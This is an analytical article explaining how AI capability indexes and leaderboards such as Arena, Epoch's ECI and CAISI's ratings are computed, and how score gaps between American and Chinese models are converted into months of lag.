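Part of that rating comes from AI judges, which compare two models' work for analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models so that no single developer's model does all the judging, but all three are American. If they prefer work that resembles their own, Chinese models would be rated slightly lower. Even a 50-point penalty on AA-Briefcase would lower a model's index score by less than 0.4 points.

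A weighted average also needs a result for every test. Artificial Analysis runs all nine tests itself, retries failed requests up to 30 times, and does not publish results affected by persistent technical failures.

scaling01 objected to the whole approach, arguing that nobody should pick weights by hand and that the index ignores how difficult and informative each test is. In July, agents and short coding tasks carried 58% of the weight. The categories have changed since, but tests in which a model works through many steps with tools still carry about 60%. scaling01 considered the index a good guide to everyday usefulness, though not to general ability.

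Artificial Analysis also publishes other weightings for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Briefcase 30% of the finance and accounting index, twice its weight in the main index. These weights reflect how often each kind of task comes up in the profession, so they have a clearer justification than an even split between four categories.

### Ratings from votes

Arena's tasks come from its visitors rather than from a fixed set. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not affect the ranking.

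Arena then fits ratings to all the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. On the Elo scale, for models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 100-point lead, for example, gives the stronger model a 64% chance.

Arena can compare two models even if voters have never seen them paired. If model A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A is rated 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C in 76%. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, and Arena (2026) says it reweights the votes so that this does not bias the ratings.

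The prediction fails if preferences don't form a consistent order. Model A might beat model B on websites but lose to it on essays. Their ratings then depend on how many visitors ask for each kind of work.

Voters can judge whether they like an answer and its tone, and whether a web page looks right. They also see some applications that contain errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. But most voters can't tell whether a research-level proof is correct, and they wouldn't notice if a good-looking web application let one user read another's data, which is the kind of bug Semgrep tested models on. A vote on one exchange is also weak evidence of whether a model could finish a job that takes a person 20 hours.

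Presentation can sway votes too. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the formula as separate factors. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of the votes. The plain formula would put it 35 points ahead. If longer answers tend to win across all pairs of models, the corrected formula attributes some of that lead to length. The correction could go too far, because some long answers win by being more thorough.

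Developers can also influence the results. Arena lets them test unreleased models under codenames, and it says developers try many variations to find the best one. If a developer tests ten nearly equal versions and releases the top scorer, that version's early rating will partly reflect luck, though new votes after release should correct this. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers.

With enough votes, Arena's ratings measure very precisely what its visitors prefer for the requests they happen to make. After 10,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their ratings is only about seven points.

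### Ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where different students may take different exams. A student who scores 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy exam. IRT estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

CAISI uses the simplest version. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question, with

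p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of solving the task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. CAISI publishes θ on the Elo scale, where one unit is about 174 points.

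Neither θ nor δ is known at the start, so a computer guesses both, predicts how often each model should solve each task, and adjusts the guesses until the predictions fit the actual results as closely as possible. In this process, CAISI gives equal weight to its five domains and to the benchmarks within each domain. Otherwise, the 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would far outweigh the 30 in the mathematics test OTIS-AIME.

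IRT doesn't remove the choice of weights. In CAISI's version, if every model attempts every task, the models rank in the same order as they would by a weighted average of their scores. The formula changes the distances between models and lets us compare them even when some results are missing.

For example, suppose model A has taken only test 1, model B has taken only test 2, and each scored 50%. Model C has taken both, scoring 73% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. If all the tasks within a test are equally hard, test 1's difficulty is one unit below C's ability and test 2's is one unit above it. A score of 50% means a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, so A is one unit below C and B is one unit above. B is therefore two units better than A, although they have the same score and never took the same test. By the formula, B would score 88% on test 1.

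CAISI used the same principle to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's full CTF-Archive score from a sample of the puzzles. In CAISI's July report, DeepSeek has no ExploitBench score. The report's overall ratings are based on 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that help connect models from different years.

Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), adds a number for each benchmark. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

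expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the difficulty of the whole benchmark, since Epoch works with benchmark scores and not individual tasks. The slope α (alpha) sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of α.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
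| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Going from ECI 140 to 150 raises the expected score by 20 points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI. A 20-point gap between two models therefore indicates a much larger difference in ability on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, interprets the slope as a measure of how varied a benchmark's tasks are. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one needs only a little more ability to solve most of the others, so the slope is steep.

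The ECI scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and benchmark results determine every other model's score. The formula uses no information about a model's developer, release date or computing power. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks count for less.

Most combinations of model and benchmark have no result. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible total. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the scale are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

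Missing scores distort an index most when a developer publishes results only for tests its model does well on. The formula then overestimates the model, because it treats the missing scores as if they would fit the same pattern. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models may be trained more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the ECI understates the gap between them and closed models.

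Epoch uses the data to set how much each test counts, but people choose which tests to include. An index built from ten mathematics tests and one coding test would mostly measure mathematics, whatever slopes the computer found.

### Is one number enough?

All of these indexes place models on a single scale. This assumes that one number can capture what a model can do, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges "is of course not the case". The paper makes the assumption anyway because it is the simplest approach, then checks how well it works.

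The single number summarized the scores fairly well. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The typical rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

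Factor analysis estimates how many separate abilities are needed to explain a set of test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models' results on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related technique on a more varied set of tests, and its main component explained about half of the variation. Some of the remaining half is noise, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores before the analysis, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

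These figures support using one number to track progress over several years, but they give much weaker support for using it to rank two rival models released in the same month. Newer AI models tend to be better at everything, and Epoch points out that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Similarly, reading and running speed go together among children aged five to fifteen because older children are better at both, but the best reader in a group of ten-year-olds may well be a slow runner.

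If abilities follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 will still put a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders nearly one time in four. This happens more often when the models have similar overall ability, as they usually do in debates about whether one country is catching up with another.

The second component in Epoch's analysis shows some of what the single number misses. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from those that are better at vision and hard mathematics. All five models at the agentic end came from Anthropic, and all five at the other end came from OpenAI. This component was only borderline statistically significant, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, and worse on GeoBench, a test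 involving images.

Epoch's analysis was not about countries, and it used models from 2025 and earlier, so it can't show whether Chinese models share a distinct pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

Epoch offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

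The difference matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. In a deep world, a Chinese model that reached the American leaders' index score would probably match them on those tasks too, while in a contingent world it might match them only on the skills its developer had worked on.

### What happens to a specialist

A specialised model and an all-rounder can get the same index score. If cyber and general tasks were equally difficult and equally weighted, CAISI's formula would give a model that solves 88% of cyber tasks and 50% of general tasks the same rating as one that solves 69% of both. The rating would underestimate the specialist's ability in cybersecurity and overestimate its ability on general tasks. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

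A model with a middling total can be much stronger in some categories than in others. Mistral Large 4, a French model, scored 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Raschka shows that its category scores ranged from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

Kimi K3 illustrates how much the choice of index can matter for a model with uneven strengths. In July it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the usual relationship between that index and the ECI, scaling01 predicted an ECI score of about 158.3. After Epoch AI's first results came in, including weak ones on FrontierMath, scaling01 calculated the score directly and got 155.5. That was within the prediction's margin of error, but lower, as one would expect for a model that is strongest at coding and agentic work.

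Scores for separate domains restore some of the detail lost in a single total. Epoch AI calculates them for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general index. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. According to Epoch AI's page listing Alexander Barry's work on the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in September 2026, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall but three points ahead in software engineering.

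Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave China's GLM-5.3 a cybersecurity score of 160 in October, against 171 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch generally requires only two informative benchmarks to score a domain, which makes such scores less reliable. Mantell and Stewart advised caution because some of the cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

### How certain is a rating?

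CAISI and Epoch publish a range with each rating. CAISI gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the statistical model's assumptions held. Epoch gives a 90% credible interval, which it considers 90% likely to contain the true value. Readers can't compare the widths directly, because the same uncertainty produces a narrower range at 90% than at 95%.

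In May, CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28. GPT-5.5 clearly leads, by 460 points with a margin of about 40 if the two errors are independent, so its odds of solving a given task are 11 to 18 times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek V4 Pro leads the small American model GPT-5.4 mini, rated 749 ± 46, by only 51 points with a margin of about 54, so CAISI's data can't establish which of those two is better.

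ECI ranges can be wide compared with the differences people argue about. The scores below are for models released in late 2025 and come from data that Epoch AI published before it adopted its current method.

| Model | Country | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
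| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 were clearly behind both American models, but Qwen3 Max's range was wide enough to overlap with Gemini 3 Pro's. The three Chinese models were within a point of each other, so the index could not be used to identify China's best.

An overlap between two models' score ranges doesn't prove that the models are equal, since both would have to be near the far ends of their ranges. Epoch's current method handles this better by generating thousands of plausible sets of scores. The share of sets in which one model beats another gives the probability that it is really ahead.

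The uncertainty range around a rating doesn't cover every source of error. Kimi K3's cyber rating in July was based only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, because the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests the American and British institutes could run. UK AISI / CAISI gave it a wider interval than other models, whose ratings used more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other cyber work than at writing exploits.

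GLM-5.2's results suggest how large that error could be. If all the tasks within each test were equally hard, GLM-5.2's scores would put it about 140 Elo points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench but only about 65 points behind on the CTF-Archive puzzles. A rating based only on exploits would therefore show a gap more than twice as large as one based only on the puzzles.

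## How is a score gap converted into months?

Analysts convert a score gap into months by finding when the leader's best model had the follower's current score. This requires judgement about which index, method and direction to use. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, different choices gave answers from about one month to eleven.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Let L(t) be the best score the leader has reached by date t, and F(t) the best score the follower has reached. The backward-looking lag on date t is the length of time b for which

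L(t − b) = F(t)

The forward-looking lag is the length of time f for which

F(t + f) = L(t)

If the follower retraces the leader's path with a fixed delay, the two lags are equal. They can separate when the leader changes pace.

Suppose the leader scores 100 on 1 January, gains one point a month until 1 July, and then gains two points a month. The follower scores 100 on 1 July and gains one point a month throughout.

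| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July, year 1 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 January, year 2 | 118 | 106 | 12 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1 July, year 2 | 130 | 112 | 18 | 9 months | 18 months |

Six months after the leader speeds up, the gap in points and the forward-looking lag have both doubled, but the backward-looking lag is still six months because the follower has only passed through scores that the leader reached at its old pace. The forward-looking lag also depends on the follower's future pace. If the follower started gaining three points a month on 1 January of year 2, it would reach 118 in four months instead of twelve.

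The number of months a score gap represents depends on the leader's pace, which has changed substantially. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among earlier models, and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A five-point gap therefore represents ten months at the earlier pace but a little over four months at the later one. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put the new pace at almost twice the old one.

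As a result, each month of lag now represents a larger difference in ability. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model has an even chance of completing. If that relationship still holds, a model about four months behind the leader in 2026 can handle tasks only half as long as the leader can.

### Four ways to find the matching date

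Developers release models weeks or months apart, so the leader rarely has an earlier model with exactly the follower's score. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, has an ECI of 139.7 in Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7).

| Method | Date when the US had R1's score | R1's lag |
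|---|---|---|
| Nearest leading model above (o1) | 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| Fitted trend line | about 14 November 2024 | 67 days |
| Interpolation | about 31 October 2024 | 81 days |
| Nearest leading model below (o1-mini) | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |

If the scores are accurate, the US had reached R1's level by the time o1 came out, so the lag was at least 34 days. This method tends to understate the lag, because o1 scored three points higher than R1 and OpenAI may have passed R1's level before it reached o1's. The lag is exactly 34 days if it is measured from when customers could first use an American model at least as good as R1.

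The closest US model that scores below R1 gives a maximum for the gap. OpenAI's best public model was still worse than R1 on 12 September, so the US reached R1's level after that date and the gap is shorter than 130 days.

Interpolation assumes that the leader improved steadily between the two releases. If the lower model scored s₁ on date t₁, the higher one scored s₂ on date t₂, and the follower scored s, the matching date is

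t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (s − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

R1's score was 51% of the way from o1-mini's to o1's, and those two models were released 96 days apart, so the matching date is 49 days after o1-mini's release. The resulting lag of 81 days could be too long or too short. For example, if OpenAI made most of its progress early in those 96 days, R1's true lag was longer.

A trend line uses all of the leader's record-setting models instead of two. scaling01 prefers this method because it does not favour either side and can show whether a gap is growing. But it depends on the analyst's choice of curve, and it smooths over sudden jumps that may be real. The lag comes out too long if the leader's releases around the matching date were below the line, and too short if they were above it. Epoch fitted the line used here to 13 models released up to June 2026, so R1's lag of 67 days also depends partly on models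 that came out more than a year after R1.

### Kimi K3, from one month to eleven

scaling01 applied these methods to Kimi K3 the day after its launch on 16 July 2026, using two indexes. On its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Fable 5, the leader, at 60. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before Kimi K3. The nearest leading model below was Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 49 days before. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than Kimi K3, but it was newer than Fable 5 and so did not affect the date.

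Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5, from scaling01, was just above that of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest leading model above | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Interpolation | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Nearest leading model below | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Fitted trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The choice of index affects the lag about twice as much as the choice of method. Moving from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI adds 3.2 to 3.8 months, depending on the method, while changing the method on a single index changes the lag by at most 1.7 months. Kimi K3 looks closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which favours its strengths in coding and agentic work.

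On both indexes, the trend lines give a longer lag than any other method. This can happen because scaling01 compared a line through China's leading models with a line through America's, so a single Chinese model that scores well above China's line does little to shorten the measured lag. That probably explains the result on the Artificial Analysis index, where scaling01 left open whether Kimi K3 was an outlier or the start of a faster trend.

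It does not explain the ECI result, because Kimi K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, as thezvi pointed out. A more likely reason is that American models in early 2026 were slightly below their own trend line. In Epoch AI's later data, the American line was at 157.1 on 5 February, when GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2.

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Mythos Preview had no official ECI, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's version of the index and got 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166.

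| Trend line | Projected to reach 161 | Months after Mythos Preview | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's best models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7–14.4 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |

These central estimates can't all be right, since China reaches a score as soon as its first company does. If Moonshot reaches the score in December, the national figure is 8.6 months, not 11. The projections differ because scaling01 fitted each line to a different set of models.

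The intervals are also too narrow, because they leave out any uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score of 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that pace, its 8.6-month gap would fall to about 6 months if Mythos Preview's true score were 158 and rise to about 13 if it were 166.

The eleven months run from April, not from July, when scaling01 published the analysis. The projected date, 7 March 2027, was less than eight months after Kimi K3's launch. scaling01 projected that China would reach one fixed model by then, not that it would draw level with the US, since American developers would have had eleven months to improve on that model.

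### Checking the estimate

Epoch AI's official score for Kimi K3, given alongside the trend in data from 1 September, was 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. This is 1.8 points above scaling01's preliminary score but within that score's 90% interval, which went up to 158.2. scaling01's rougher prediction of 158.3, converted from the Artificial Analysis score, was closer.

Part of the 1.8-point rise in Kimi K3's score comes from a shift in the scale. Epoch AI recalculates all scores together whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own results have not. Kimi K3 was almost exactly level with GPT-5.3 Codex in July and 1.1 points ahead in September, so the shift in the scale accounts for the other 0.7 points or so.

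The estimated lag barely changed. Kimi K3 still scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range from the nearest models remained 4.4 to 5.3 months. Interpolating with the official scores gives 4.9 months, and comparing Kimi K3's score with Epoch's trend line for American models gives 5.1.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the spacing of American releases. It does not include the uncertainty in Kimi K3's own score, which is larger. If the model's true ECI were 154.7, the first leading American model above it would be GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag would be 7.1 months. If it were 159.7, the first would be GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag would be 2.8 months. These figures still leave out the uncertainty in the American scores. The official data therefore support "roughly five months, give or take two" better than the narrower range.

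### Why a lag grows when no score changes

Raschka measured the lag of open-weight models with the nearest-above method. For each model, he took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. He took the scores from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability.

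Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. Its score was 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind with the same score, because the matching date was still 1 September.

A backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. The leader's newer models do not affect it. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag would still have been 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 500. A reader also needs the gap in points to see how far the leader has moved ahead.

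When the follower does release a better model, the matching date jumps forward and the lag drops. If every new model is d months behind when it comes out, and the follower releases one every P months, the lag climbs from d to d + P and then falls back to d. Its average is

d + P/2

If a country's models are two months behind at launch and its launches are four months apart, it is four months behind on average and almost six months behind just before each new release. News coverage is heaviest at launches, when the lag is smallest.

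EconoTimes reported Raschka's result as showing that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached an American model's level "within 93 days". That figure includes the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights, so Kimi took at most 64 days to reach that level. Even 64 days may be too many, because Artificial Analysis had already scored Kimi in October. Using Kimi's launch date instead of the date its weights were published would give 60 days or fewer.

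Raschka's method also puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out, compared with a 37-day gap with Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Both indexes come from Artificial Analysis, and both figures compare Kimi K3 with the nearest closed model that scores higher.

### The seven-month average

The longest series of US-China lags comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The average is based on scores from January 2023 to December 2025, so it excludes Kimi K3 and all other models from 2026.

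For each day in the period, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and found the last date on which the leading American model had been no better. The lag was the time between those two dates. Epoch left out the first model in each country's series, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the frontier.

The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Epoch averaged the lag over days, so its seven-month figure includes the long waits between Chinese releases. A lag measured on launch day will usually be shorter than this average even if the gap has not narrowed, so comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days with Epoch's seven months would exaggerate China's progress.

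Epoch treated scores within one point of each other as equal, and this rule can change the lag by more than a month. In the September data, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.2 points higher than Kimi K3, so under this rule Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at launch. If Kimi K3 had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have counted as equal to GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag would have been 2.8 months.

The four-month minimum is also uncertain. In the September 2026 scores, no leading American model was better than DeepSeek-R1 until o1 came out, so Epoch's rule would put R1 only about five weeks behind at its release. Revisions to the scores probably explain why this gap is shorter than the published minimum. The average gap is more robust because each release affects only part of the period.

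The gap in months also depends on how strictly a match is defined. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open-weight with closed models each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the plausible sets of scores that Epoch generates to measure uncertainty.

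This rule favors the follower, since a model can count as having caught up when it is probably still worse. If Epoch AI had instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

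## Why do leaderboards disagree about whether the gap is closing?

The finding that the gap had "effectively closed" rests on two ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 on Arena's leaderboard of user votes. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI reported the 39-point difference as an American lead of 2.7%, which is 39 divided by the Chinese model's rating.

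A percentage of an Arena rating has no meaning, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all of Arena's predictions about votes unchanged but reduce the American lead to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. The same lead in points also becomes a smaller percentage as models improve. The top rating was 1,322 in early 2023, when a 39-point lead would have been 3.0%.

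The 39 points do have a meaning. Under Arena's formula, they predict that Opus 4.6 will win

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 55.6%

of the votes between the two models. Visitors would prefer the Chinese model's answer about 44 times in 100.

Stanford's data don't show the gap closing during the year before the report, either. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had a rating of 1,400 and the best American model, OpenAI's o1, had 1,405. That five-point lead corresponds to 50.7% of the votes. The American lead was larger in March 2026, 13 months later, and Stanford HAI says the gap fluctuated in between. The big narrowing came before 2025, as the substantial American lead of 2023 shrank to almost nothing.

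How a gap was described depended on its starting point. The same chapter compares closed models with open-weight ones on the same leaderboard, where the closed models' lead grew from seven points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026. Stanford HAI said that gap had "reopened". The two gaps got opposite descriptions although they are nearly equal, since a 49-point lead corresponds to 57.0% of the votes and a 39-point lead to 55.6%.

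Press coverage made the change look even bigger. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), from the technology site TNW, reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in test scores across several benchmarks, and the later one is a share of an Arena rating, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much the gap narrowed.

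### What Arena's votes can show

Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and release only the best. They also found that some developers had more access to Arena's data than others, and that training on such data improved a model's results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating might therefore partly reflect tuning for Arena. Stanford HAI reports that critics accused Meta of tuning variants of Llama 4 for leaderboards, though Meta disputed this.

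Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and picks the one with the highest rating. If each version gets about 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of the ten ratings will at first be about 17 points too high on average, which is over two-fifths of the 39-point gap. Developers in both countries can do this, so whether it widens or narrows the gap depends on which country's developers do it more.

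Arena still allows such testing, but it discloses the testing and reweights its votes. Neither step helps if a developer has trained its model to please Arena's visitors.

Stanford HAI based its 2.7% figure on Arena ratings that correct for length and formatting, so style is less likely to have skewed it.

In Arena's favour, it has no fixed answer key that could end up in a model's training data, because visitors bring their own requests. Stanford HAI argues that visitors' votes capture practical usefulness that structured benchmarks miss, but calls them a complement to other tests rather than an absolute measure of quality. Surge AI's expert graders also found the two countries' models close on everyday questions. The Chinese model's 44% share of the votes is therefore decent evidence that people with ordinary requests would lose little by using it. It was a mistake, though, to describe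 this near-tie in user preference as one in AI performance.

### Where "around 3 percent" came from

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that China's top models were "around 3 percent" behind, the smallest gap on record, and cited Stanford's 2.7% further down. The two figures have only their size in common, but a reader could easily take the second as confirmation of the first.

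The 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, and the newspaper didn't name the test behind it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 identified the test as LiveBench in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 2.8% of either score. DeepSeek's model came sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst, judged the model comparable with the leading American systems but cautioned that such rankings keep changing.

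LiveBench covers mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and following instructions, using questions with objectively correct answers. A score of zero means no credit, so percentage differences between LiveBench scores are meaningful. The gap still looks small when the scores are converted to odds. The implied odds of a right answer are 5.0 to 1 for Anthropic's model and 4.3 to 1 for DeepSeek's, a ratio of only 1.2.

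"Three percent behind" fairly described one leaderboard, but the same DeepSeek model was much further behind on other tests. In September, ARC Prize measured it at 72.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-6 had scored 95.0%. That is a sevenfold difference in the odds of solving a puzzle.

Bloomberg's figures show the gap falling steadily, from about 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May, 6% in June (TNW, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*) and 3% in September. However, UK AISI's *LiveBench*, the documentation for the institute's own version of the test, explains that LiveBench's developers replace all the questions every six months. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* adds that each release has its own tasks and scoring rules. If the developers kept to the six-month schedule, Bloomberg's series covers at least two different tests. Replacing questions often is a good defence against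 memorised answers, but it makes a long trend harder to interpret.

### Trends that point in different directions

Analysts who tracked the gap over time disagreed even about whether it was widening or narrowing. Their comparisons also used different models, time periods and kinds of test.

| Measure | Models compared | Period | Finding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings | US and China | February 2025 to March 2026 | 5 points, then 39 | Wider |
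| LiveBench | US and China | Early to September 2026 | 15%, then 3% | Narrower |
| British government's cyber tests | Closed and open-weight | 2025 to mid-2026 | 6–10 months, then 4–7 | Narrower |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Closed and open-weight | 2023 to October 2025, then January to May 2026 | 3 months, then 4 | Slightly wider |
| US government's rating in five domains | US and China | Up to May 2026 | Diverging trend lines | Wider |
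| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | US and China | Up to July 2026 | Chinese lead projected for late 2027 | Narrower |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | US and China | Up to July 2026 | No Chinese lead projected | Not closing |

Some of these findings don't conflict, because they measure different gaps. Two rows compare closed models with open-weight ones, and that gap can move differently from the one between the countries. In mid-2024 the open-weight gap disappeared for a while. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1-405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. But Llama is an American model, and China's lag had peaked at 14 months only two months before Llama's release.

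The apparent widening in Epoch's open-weight figures, from three months to four, is too small to rely on. The earlier average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so four months is well within that interval. Epoch also changed its method. In October 2025 it averaged the delay over capability levels, measuring how long after the leader the best open-weight model reached each one, and for 2026 it averaged over calendar days. In index points, the average gap went from seven to eight, and the earlier figure had an interval from 0 to 14.

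The British evidence of narrowing in cybersecurity is firmer, but only for short tasks. On those, AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months and DeepSeek V4 Pro by five, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 lagged by nearly seven months, which is within that earlier range. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity, so DeepSeek's lag on that test must have been longer than seven months. AISI's summary of "4 to 7 months" omits this result.

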